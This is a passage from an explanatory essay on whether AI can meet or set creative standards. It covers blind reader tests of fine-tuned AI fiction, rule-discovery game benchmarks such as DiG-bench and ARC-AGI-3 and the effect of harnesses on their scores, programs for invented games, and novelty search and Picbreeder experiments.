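The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. The training data left out the passages that the writers had to recreate.

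The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. To judge quality, both groups chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to it. The table shows how often they picked the AI's version.

| Readers | Prompted, quality | Prompted, style | Fine-tuned, quality | Fine-tuned, style |
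|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

(Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, and the figures for prompted models are conversions. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes it the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means 58%, not 65%.)

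The trained writers clearly preferred human work to the prompted models' work, but leaned towards the AI's work once the models were fine-tuned. General readers already preferred the prompted models' writing, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. Agreement among the trained writers about quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67. Among general readers it was 0.08 before and 0.12 afterwards, so they favoured the AI as a group but hardly agreed about individual pairs.

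Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the same experiment with a panel of 131 general readers and reported majority verdicts. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI text in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. Majority verdicts make a preference look stronger than it is among individual judges. If three judges each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, their majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

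When the judges explained their choices, general readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the syntax. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, even though Wallace was famous for long sentences.

Fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly by removing habits that made the text recognisable as AI-written. A detection program identified 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. When the models were only prompted, trained writers were much less likely to choose excerpts that the program rated as AI-like, and clichés explained about a sixth of that effect.

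Several features of the experiment favoured the AI. The summaries supplied the events, so nobody had to invent a plot. The fine-tuned models were trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered. Readers compared the AI's imitations with those by human writers, because the researchers feared that readers would recognise the authors' own passages, so the result does not show that readers prefer imitations of Atwood to her own writing. On the other hand, the three models are old by late 2026, and newer ones might do better from a prompt alone.

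### Later tests

Other blind tests also found a preference for AI writing, though on similarly short texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) argues that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. The quiz also described a sentence from McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* as clunky, while a LessWrong post, *hot take problems with ai prose*, calls it perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages.

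Readers' beliefs about the author can also affect how they judge a story. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) had about 1,500 people each read one story. Three of the stories came from literary journals and three from ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*. Readers rated the AI stories higher and found them more absorbing, but they also rated stories higher when the researchers had labelled them as human-written. *Know Your Author* (2026), a smaller preregistered experiment, found no reliable effect of such labels, though with about 250 readers it could easily have missed a modest one.

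Tests with longer or more complete works are less favourable to AI. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared episodes of short dramas and preferred the human script in 47 of 75 judgements and the AI script in 21. They most often criticised the AI's dialogue. Two of the five had co-written the paper, but the losing system was their own. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave keen readers 8,000-word book excerpts in a human and an AI translation. When they read closely, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons. Neither result shows how AI would do with an original novel, because the first test used short dramas and the second used translations, where the original author supplies the story.

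### One good story and a whole literature

A reader might prefer every one of a hundred AI stories to its human rival and still be bored by the tenth, if all hundred are alike. Comparisons between pairs cannot detect this. Suppose the best story a model can write has a score of 8, and ten different stories would average 7. A model that maximises the total score will write the best story ten times and get 80 instead of 70. To reward variety, developers would have to score the whole collection, for example by

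(sum of the stories' scores) − λ × (sum of the similarities between pairs),

and then decide how large λ should be and what counts as similar.

An early experiment found that AI help can improve stories while making them more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Other people rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept help that made the collection as a whole less varied.

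Later research examined stories that models write by themselves. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found plot elements that recur across a model's stories, whereas human plots rarely recur. The largest comparison is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model to infer a writing prompt for each of 10,272 published human stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time.

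A classifier that used only questions about the narrative, not the prose style, scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure when distinguishing human from AI stories. It did just as well after the researchers edited the style. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. The AI stories came from five models but clustered together, and the human stories varied more.

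Some of that variety is to be expected, since many authors wrote the human stories and only five models wrote the rest. A fairer test of creativity would compare a model with one person who had written thousands of stories. But the original comparison may be more relevant to readers, because a few models could supply much of what they read. Russell and colleagues report that a detection program flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated.

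Researchers still disagree about how much different models converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they give very similar answers to open-ended requests, citing as its main example that their metaphors for time fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined the same responses with several methods and did not find two clusters. They also criticised the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. This difference in topic explained much of the apparent similarity, but not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so how people use the models may be part of the problem.

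### Meeting a standard and setting one

The fine-tuned models satisfied many readers, including trained ones, although nobody had defined good writing for the models. So the lack of a formal objective did not prevent the automation of short passages in a known style. But the test of style rewarded closeness to an existing author, so a passage that departed from Marilynne Robinson's manner and improved on it would have lost. The models also learned from books Robinson had already written, so their success does not show that a model trained only on earlier writers could have arrived at her style.

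Quality comparisons can also penalise originality. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards, one admitted judging mainly on readability and worried that they had chosen the easier text over something more original. A preference model trained on readers' choices in 1851 would probably have given *Moby-Dick* a low score.

Most human writers do not set new standards either, and many begin by imitating. Benjamin Nugent has said that he spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. Nugent could eventually decide to stop trying to sound like Saunders, whereas a model fine-tuned on Saunders gets a worse training score whenever it departs from him. Developers could train for something else, or have a model produce thousands of strange stories and keep a few that current readers dislike, as a search without a fixed target might. It could take decades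 to find out whether one of those stories set a new standard, because that would depend on what later writers and readers did with it.

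## Games with hidden rules, and games people invent

A computer game has an exact written definition of winning, even if the player doesn't know it, whereas nobody has written down what makes a novel good. Unlike poker players, who know the rules and have to guess the cards, players of the games below start without knowing the rules or the aim, and have to discover both by pressing keys and watching what happens.

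### Building a bridge out of letters

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, August 2026) presents 70 handmade text games. Each game shows a short string of characters, usually on a single line, and the player responds with one character at a time. The player completes a level by reaching a certain state, but has to work out which one. A player who exceeds a level's step limit loses a life, and the game ends when no lives are left. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth whenever knights outnumber them.

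In the game P-21, a player who has passed the second level knows that pressing a full stop while holding the letter n builds a bridge. The third level has a barrier three characters wide, written vvv, and the bridge is too short to cross it.

The player could keep trying things at the barrier, but every attempt uses up steps. Many of the games therefore include a sandbox, where the player can experiment without using the level's steps or risking a life. It usually starts from a different position, so the player can't work out a solution there and copy it. In the sandbox, the player discovers that standing on a ~ while building a bridge makes the bridge three times as long. It is too late to win the real level, so the player lets the remaining steps run out and starts it again. This time the player carries the ~ to the barrier, stands on it, activates the n and walks across to the goal, marked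 g.

The experiment in the sandbox brought the player no closer to the goal, and its only value was what the player learned from it. Battleday and colleagues wanted to reward that kind of exploration, so they don't penalise a player for taking extra steps within the limit.

### What it is worth to know the rules

Eight models played all 70 games. Claude Opus 5 won the most, with 50, and the weakest model won one. On the 20 hardest games, the models scored only 9 even when the best model was taken for each game.

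Besides not knowing the rules, a model might score low because it loses track of a long game, or because it plans badly even when it understands what is going on. To find out how much the hidden rules mattered, Battleday and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro again with a short description of how each game worked and what counted as winning, but no strategy. Gemini won 18 games without the rules and 69 with them. On the one game it still lost, it passed seven of the eight levels instead of two.

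The model and the games were the same in both conditions, so ignorance of the rules accounts for nearly all the difference. Once Gemini knew the rules, it could plan and remember well enough to win, and it almost stopped using the sandbox. But the descriptions covered both the mechanics and the winning condition, so the comparison doesn't separate the difficulty of learning how a game works from that of learning its goal.

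Most of the models played each game only once, so luck affects their totals. The human standard is also easy to misread. Battleday and colleagues report that at least one person won every game on a first attempt, which is not the same as an average person winning every game. Suppose ten people try each game and each has a 25% chance of winning it. The chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%,

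so the group would beat about 66 of the 70 games even though a typical member won only 17 or 18. The players were also keen on puzzles, since the researchers recruited partly from puzzle-solving communities. Some played for more than an hour without a break. The human results establish that people can solve the games without special information, which was their purpose, but they don't show that Opus 5 is worse than most people.

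### Writing the rules down as a program

A language model normally keeps track of what it has learned in prose, which can be vague or contradict itself. In September 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, described a system that makes the model write its theory of the game as a program instead. Schema is a *harness*, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its records and gives it tools. The program takes the current observation o, the action a and an internal record z, and predicts what will happen next:

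P(z, o, a) = (next observation, next z).

The model can use this program in four ways.

1. It writes or revises the program to express its current guess about the rules.
2. The harness replays every move so far through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. The model searches for a plan inside the program, which costs no moves in the real game. The plan can aim at winning or at setting up an experiment.
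4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Without the check in the last step, a version of Schema ran out of energy in a visual game where the player needs energy to move. It was following a 43-move plan that treated refuelling stations as reusable. The first move showed that a station disappears after use, but the system made the other 42 moves anyway and returned to the spot where the station had been.

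The DiG-bench game P-3 shows how a player can improve a guess about the rules. The player types strings of the letters a, b, c and d, and the game accepts or rejects them according to a hidden rule. Practice has no penalty, but the player loses a life for each mistake in the quiz that follows. On the third level, GPT-6 Astra used Schema to make twelve practice queries.

| Guess at the time | Accepted | Rejected |
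|---|---|---|
| None yet | a | |
| Ends in a | | b, c, d, ab, ba |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac | |
| Has more a's than b's | baa, cad | abba |

The rejection of ba disproved the first guess, and the acceptance of ac disproved the second. The third guess fitted all twelve answers, and Astra then classified all eight quiz strings correctly.

A rule can fit every past observation and still be wrong. The twelve answers also fit the rule "contains an a, and has different numbers of a's and b's". That rule would have accepted dbdacb, which has one a and two b's, but the correct answer in the quiz was no. Astra would have lost two lives in all by using it. Schema's check can eliminate theories that contradict the record, but the model still has to choose among the rest, as scientists do.

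At maximum reasoning effort, Astra won all 21 public DiG-bench games in the best of three runs with Schema, compared with 19 in a basic harness. It won 20 in each of the other two Schema runs, for an average of 20.3, while it averaged 18 with the basic harness. The gap was much wider at medium effort, where Astra averaged 19.3 wins with Schema and 8.7 with the basic harness. Most of the remaining failures were in the hardest of the seven tiers, where Astra won 17 of 27 attempts with Schema and 5 with the basic harness across all effort levels.

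These results qualify an earlier finding by Battleday and colleagues, who tried five general-purpose agent systems on the hardest games and saw no improvement where they could compare the same model with and without one. A harness built for testing theories can evidently help, at least with a stronger model. But Zeng and colleagues tested only the public games, and the other 49 remain private. People also supplied part of the method by designing a system that checks each new theory against all the old evidence, though the model still had to come up with the theories and decide what to test.

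### ARC-AGI-3 from launch to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses visual games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, again with no instructions for the player. When it launched in March 2026, the highest score among leading systems was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

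The percentages are not shares of games won. The score for a game compares the player's moves with those of people who were also playing for the first time. If h is the human number of moves on level l and a is the player's, the score is

Σ l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) / Σ l,

where the upper sum covers only the levels the player completed and the lower sum covers them all. (A further cap stops fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.) A player who completes all six levels of a game but takes twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore scores only 25%. One who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%.

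Scores stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In figures that Zeng and colleagues collected from ARC Prize, scores then rose to 1.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May, and to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both released in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize ran both tests itself on unpublished games.

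The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets too long, so that the model can keep using earlier work. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 98.4% at all four effort levels from medium to maximum. A likely explanation is that the extra effort in the Standard harness went partly into repeating reasoning the model had already done.

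OpenAI had described this problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness at that time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but its explanation fits what ARC Prize later measured with Astra.

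Zeng and colleagues tested the same model on the same public games in two other harnesses, so the effect of the surrounding software is unusually clear.

| GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old material summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which can keep notes and run programs | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

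Astra's 99.9% depended on a better model as well as the harness, since much the same two settings took Sol to only 38.3%. The headline of Constantin (2026) in The Next Web, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting the software. The choice of harness depends on the purpose, since the Standard one is better for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter is closer to how people use Astra in practice. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so the benchmark's human baseline of 100% does not describe a typical person's performance.

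Trouble interpreting the visuals may also have lowered early scores. Battleday and colleagues made text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, keeping the logic as close to the originals as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an official score of 0.4% on the visual benchmark, completed every level of all five. The comparison is rough because the harness also differed and some of the original puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly, but inferring the rules was probably not the only obstacle.

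OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a tiny gain over 99.9% if the model used an adapter, but a very large one over 62.7% if it ran in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's September figures remain the firmer evidence because ARC Prize measured them itself and specified both conditions.

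### The designers already know what counts as winning

Each of these games has a formal objective, although the player cannot see it. A designer decided that crossing the barrier and reaching g would complete the level, and the game's code checks whether this has happened. The level number goes up after every success, so a player who suspects that the aim is to reach g can test that guess by going there. Researchers deciding what is worth discovering have no comparable verifier.

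DiG-bench's instructions also tell the models to reach as high a level as possible and promise a bonus for each level. A model therefore knows from the start that it should advance through the levels, and has to discover only how. If a player ignored the levels and filled the screen with lilies, the benchmark would record a failure, even if the player enjoyed doing it. High scores on these benchmarks are good evidence that a system can discover rules that someone else wrote, but not that it can choose an aim of its own.

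### Turning people's games into programs

People set their own goals whenever they make up a game. A child decides to cross the room without touching the carpet, or an office worker tries to throw paper balls into a bin from further and further away. These goals seem hard to formalize because they are whimsical and the player can change them at any moment.

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Guy Davidson and colleagues tested whether a formal language could express the games people invent. They asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom, with objects such as balls, blocks and a bin, and to invent a single-player game with a score. They translated 98 of these games into programs, each of which can calculate the score from a record of what a player did.

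Suppose someone invents a game in which a ball thrown into the bin earns one point from the rug and two from the doorway. Checking where the balls end up is not enough, because the player could have walked over and dropped them in. The program has to look for a sequence. First the player holds a ball while standing on the rug or in the doorway, then the ball moves without anyone holding it, and finally it comes to rest in the bin. The score is

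(successful throws from the rug) + 2 × (successful throws from the doorway).

If the player lands three balls from the rug and one from the doorway, and drops another in by hand, the program awards five points.

This is good evidence that playful goals can be formalised. The people who invented the games hadn't written any code, yet a small set of reusable parts could express what they meant by doing well. To produce new games from the same parts, Davidson and colleagues trained a system to distinguish the human games from corrupted versions, then used it to search for other promising programs. Human evaluators could not tell the generated games from the human ones when the generated games were of kinds people had also invented.

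The evidence covers only some kinds of play. The researchers asked for games with a score, so they were likely to get goals that suited a program. Two children pretending to run a hospital may have no idea what it would mean to score well at it. The games were also translated into programs only after people had invented them. A program for the bin game captures which throws count, but not why someone chose that game over stacking the blocks, or when they would get bored and change the rules.

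### Judging whether a game is fair or fun

Someone who invents a game for others has to judge whether it is worth playing, ideally before anyone has played it. Katherine Collins and colleagues examined how well AI models do this in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They used more than 100 new board games and compared the models' judgements with those of people and of programs that calculate how the games would go. They asked what result to expect, which indicates whether the game is fair to both players, and how much fun the game would be.

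Fairness is harder to formalise than it seems, because it depends on who is playing. A computer can work out what happens when both sides play perfectly, but the result may not hold for other players. Two perfect players at noughts and crosses always draw, so the game is fair for them. If both players choose their squares at random, the first player wins about 58% of the time and the second about 29%. Two six-year-olds are somewhere in between, so going first still gives one of them an advantage.

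Collins and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length generally agreed with people better than ordinary language models did. However, as models came closer to the result of perfect play, their judgements matched people's less well. A model can therefore be right about the mathematics of a game but wrong about how the game will seem to its players. For someone designing a family game, misjudging how it will seem to players may be worse than getting the mathematics wrong.

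The models judged fun more unevenly, as one would expect, since fun is harder to measure. No calculation gives the correct amount of fun, so the researchers could only compare the models' judgements with human ratings. Agreement with those ratings is a useful proxy, and a designer could use a model to discard obviously dull ideas before testing the rest on people. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and later models may well match the ratings better.

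Even a perfect match would describe only how much the raters expected to enjoy a game when they first read its rules, and people's enjoyment changes as they play. A young child can be absorbed by noughts and crosses for an afternoon, until she learns how to avoid losing and every game with a careful opponent ends in a draw. The rules and the winning condition haven't changed, and a program would still score each game correctly, but she now wants to play something else.

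## Maze and picture-breeding experiments: searching without a target

A player of DiG-bench can tell that reaching a new level is progress, but in many searches nobody knows what progress looks like until the search is over. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that rewarding apparent progress towards an ambitious goal can therefore prevent a search from reaching it. One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push further in. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, knowing how close a search seems to be to its goal is less useful the more ambitious the goal is.

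### A dead end near the exit

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from the exit of a maze. One corridor leads to a dead end just 2 metres from the exit, but on the wrong side of a wall. The correct route takes the robot as far as 14 metres from the exit before curving back. If a program scores robots by how close to the exit they finish, a robot in the dead end scores better than one that has covered half the correct route. If the program keeps only the high scorers, all its robots soon end up in the dead end, and any robot that leaves gets a worse score. Lehman and Stanley call a score *deceptive* when it leads a search in the wrong direction like this.

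The goal is clear, since anyone can check whether a robot has reached the exit. But straight-line distance to the exit is a poor proxy for progress. The remaining distance along the corridors would be a much better proxy, but only someone who already knows the route can measure it. Lehman and Stanley think ambitious problems are usually like this, because nobody can identify the intermediate steps in advance.

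### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with small neural networks that steered simulated robots through two mazes. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT started with simple networks, chose some as parents and produced altered versions, sometimes with extra connections. In the goal-directed version, the parents were the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit. They called their alternative *novelty search*.

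1. Run each network and record its robot's behaviour, which in this case is simply where the robot finishes.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, and calculate the average distance to them.
3. Add the behaviour to the archive if that average is above a threshold.
4. Choose the networks with the highest averages as parents, and vary them to produce new networks.
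5. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the exit.

The score in the second step is

novelty(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k,

where x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. With k = 2, a robot that finishes 1 and 3 metres from its neighbours scores 2. One that finishes 10 and 14 metres from its neighbours scores 12, even if it is further from the exit. (In the mazes, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances, which favour outliers even more.) The first robot to find the dead end gets a high score, but the fiftieth gets almost nothing, so the search moves on.

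Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run. As a control, they also chose parents at random.

| How the program chose parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting parents by their closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. Even on the medium maze, goal-directed search needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result shows how badly a plausible score can mislead a search, but not how often real problems mislead a search this way.

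They also tried both methods on a simulated two-legged robot. A score for distance can favour a robot that falls as far forward as possible, which doesn't help it learn to walk. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, but once those run out, the robot has to stay upright to do something new. Its robots walked significantly further than those from the goal-directed search.

### What counts as different

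Novelty search still needs someone to decide which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot finished because the task was to get somewhere. If they had counted turns instead, the search might have filled its archive with robots spinning on the spot. They acknowledge that the choice of what to record steers the search. In one control, they recorded only a robot's distance from the exit, so robots on opposite sides of the exit could look identical, and the search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

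The description did not have to be precise, though. When the researchers divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and recorded only the square where each robot finished, novelty search took about three times as long but still found the exit. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path made no significant difference. The researchers had to know that location mattered, but not which route led to the exit.

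The maze's outer walls also guided the search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could wander off into an unlimited empty area, where every slight change of direction led somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in only 2. Many spaces of possible designs are more like the open area than the enclosed maze. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, so a program could keep producing new nonsense indefinitely.

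Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist who also paints, doubts that novelty search is an alternative to optimisation. In *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022), he points out that when researchers use it to find paths, it is essentially a variant of a classic goal-directed planning method. Novelty search does maximise a number at every step, but the ranking changes as the archive grows, so no particular behaviour remains the target.

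### Breeding pictures

Visitors to the website Picbreeder saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked, and the site bred a new set from them. After several generations, a visitor could publish the result, and anyone else could continue from it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues explain in *Picbreeder* (2011) that continuing from other people's images mattered because one person usually gets tired after 10 to 20 generations. By the time of the paper, users had published more than 7,000 images from over 140,000 generations in total.

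Each image comes from its own small network, which calculates the colour or shade of each pixel from its position and its distance from the centre. Some parts of the network compute a wave, which can produce stripes. Others compute a bell curve, which can make the left and right halves match. Picbreeder also used NEAT, so networks started small and gained parts over the generations. A part added after a symmetrical one could inherit its symmetry.

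One lineage on Picbreeder led to a striking picture of a skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users chose those images because they liked them, without trying to make a skull. Secretan and colleagues concede that Picbreeder could not match expert designers and that most visitors showed little interest in breeding images.

### Trying to breed the same pictures on purpose

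In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) turned six Picbreeder images into targets. They used the same algorithm and type of network as Picbreeder, but replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each image, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15.

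| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original | Average connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would make the problem worse. The early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a more accurate comparison would make the search even more likely to reject them. Woolley and Stanley also think the successful networks were so large because the search improved the image one piece at a time and added a new part to the network for each piece.

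The comparison favors Picbreeder's users, because they could choose any interesting picture and never had to find a skull. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Their experiment therefore shows that resemblance is a poor guide to these targets, but it doesn't show that a search without a target would reach them more often. They answer that an algorithm deserves credit for regularly producing interesting things, even if it never produces the same thing twice. That seems fair, but doing so is a different achievement from reaching an ambitious goal.

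### Whether artists have goals

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman applied their argument to human creativity. One of their examples is Elvis Presley, whose signature sound came from playing around in the studio. Hertzmann objects that Elvis and his band did have the objective of recording a good song. He describes a similar scene in January 1969, when the Beatles had only a few weeks to make an album. Paul McCartney improvised on his guitar until he found the melody that became "Get Back". The band considered turning it into a protest song about anti-immigration policies. If they had, listeners would probably have assumed that the song began with its political message, even though the tune came first.

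The Beatles had the goal of making a good song, but this wasn't a formal objective, because they had no rule that ranked every possible song and so no score to show whether the next chord was progress. Hertzmann's account also explains why they kept that melody, whereas a search for novelty alone would have moved on to the next unusual noise.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent, a different kind of optimisation, can reproduce the skull almost exactly. It repeatedly adjusts all of a network's connection strengths to reduce the error in the picture. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the Picbreeder network into layers, gave it new random connection strengths and trained it this way. The training failed when they kept the network's original layout. Woolley and Stanley's failures therefore depended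 partly on their search method, not only on having a target.

The two networks work very differently inside. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear early and later parts build on them. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained network distort the whole face. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's structure *unified* and *factored*, because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's structure *fractured* and *entangled*, and compare it to software in which someone has copied the same instructions into many places.

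They suspect that large AI models have the same flaw, but present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that Picbreeder is a toy domain. As one sign of the flaw, they cite GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the total of chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. The comparison of the two skull networks cannot establish that having a target caused the mess, because the Picbreeder network grew from a few parts as people chose among its variations, whereas gradient descent trained all the connections of a full-sized network at once.

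The difference has practical consequences. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained both kinds of network, using only part of the image, to open the skull's mouth and then close it again, for 30 rounds. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the gradient-trained network's image gradually deteriorated. Changes to a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. But when they painted an X on one side of the skull and used that as the new target, the Picbreeder network's image deteriorated badly too.

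Most of the changes in these tests were made by adjusting the Picbreeder networks themselves, which probably favoured those networks. They kept their advantage on two changes drawn by an image-editing model, although some other edited targets worked less well. Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to imitate the Picbreeder networks' internal structure, and these forgot less than ordinary ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) likewise proposes an extra training score that encourages this regular structure. So a search without a target can discover a useful property that researchers then write into an objective.

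### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods search for many solutions that are both different and good. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the researcher divides the possible behaviours into cells. The program varies a solution from one cell, checks which cell the result belongs to, and keeps the result if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

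In the maze, the program could treat each square of floor as a cell and keep the robot that reached it fastest. A robot in a distant corner would then compete only with others that finish there, so robots in the dead end could not displace it. Its descendants might land in other cells and eventually reach the exit. Similarly, a Picbreeder user breeding an egg noticed a teapot and pursued that instead. Kumar and colleagues cite several experiments in which encouraging such changes of goal improved performance.

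Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in 2015 to collect about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much each leg touched the ground. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried promising gaits from the collection and in less than two minutes found one that worked. A gait that hardly uses one leg may be slow for an undamaged robot, so a search for the single fastest gait would have discarded it.

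A limited number of cells also stops the search from wandering endlessly, as it did outside the maze. But people still have to choose the cells and how to score quality within each one. Walking speed is easy to measure, but there is no agreed way to score the short stories in a genre.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

Random noise is always different, but few people would watch it for long. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Suppose the observer has seen everything up to time t and tries to predict what the system will produce at a later time T. Let L(t, T) be the average error of that prediction. The two conditions are:

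- *Novelty:* for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- *Learnability:* whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later. The second means that an observer who keeps learning will predict better. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once viewers have learned how often each shade appears, the static never becomes harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns fails the second, because earlier patterns don't help viewers predict the next one.

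Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's measure of error determine what is interesting, so someone has to decide which differences matter, as with novelty search.

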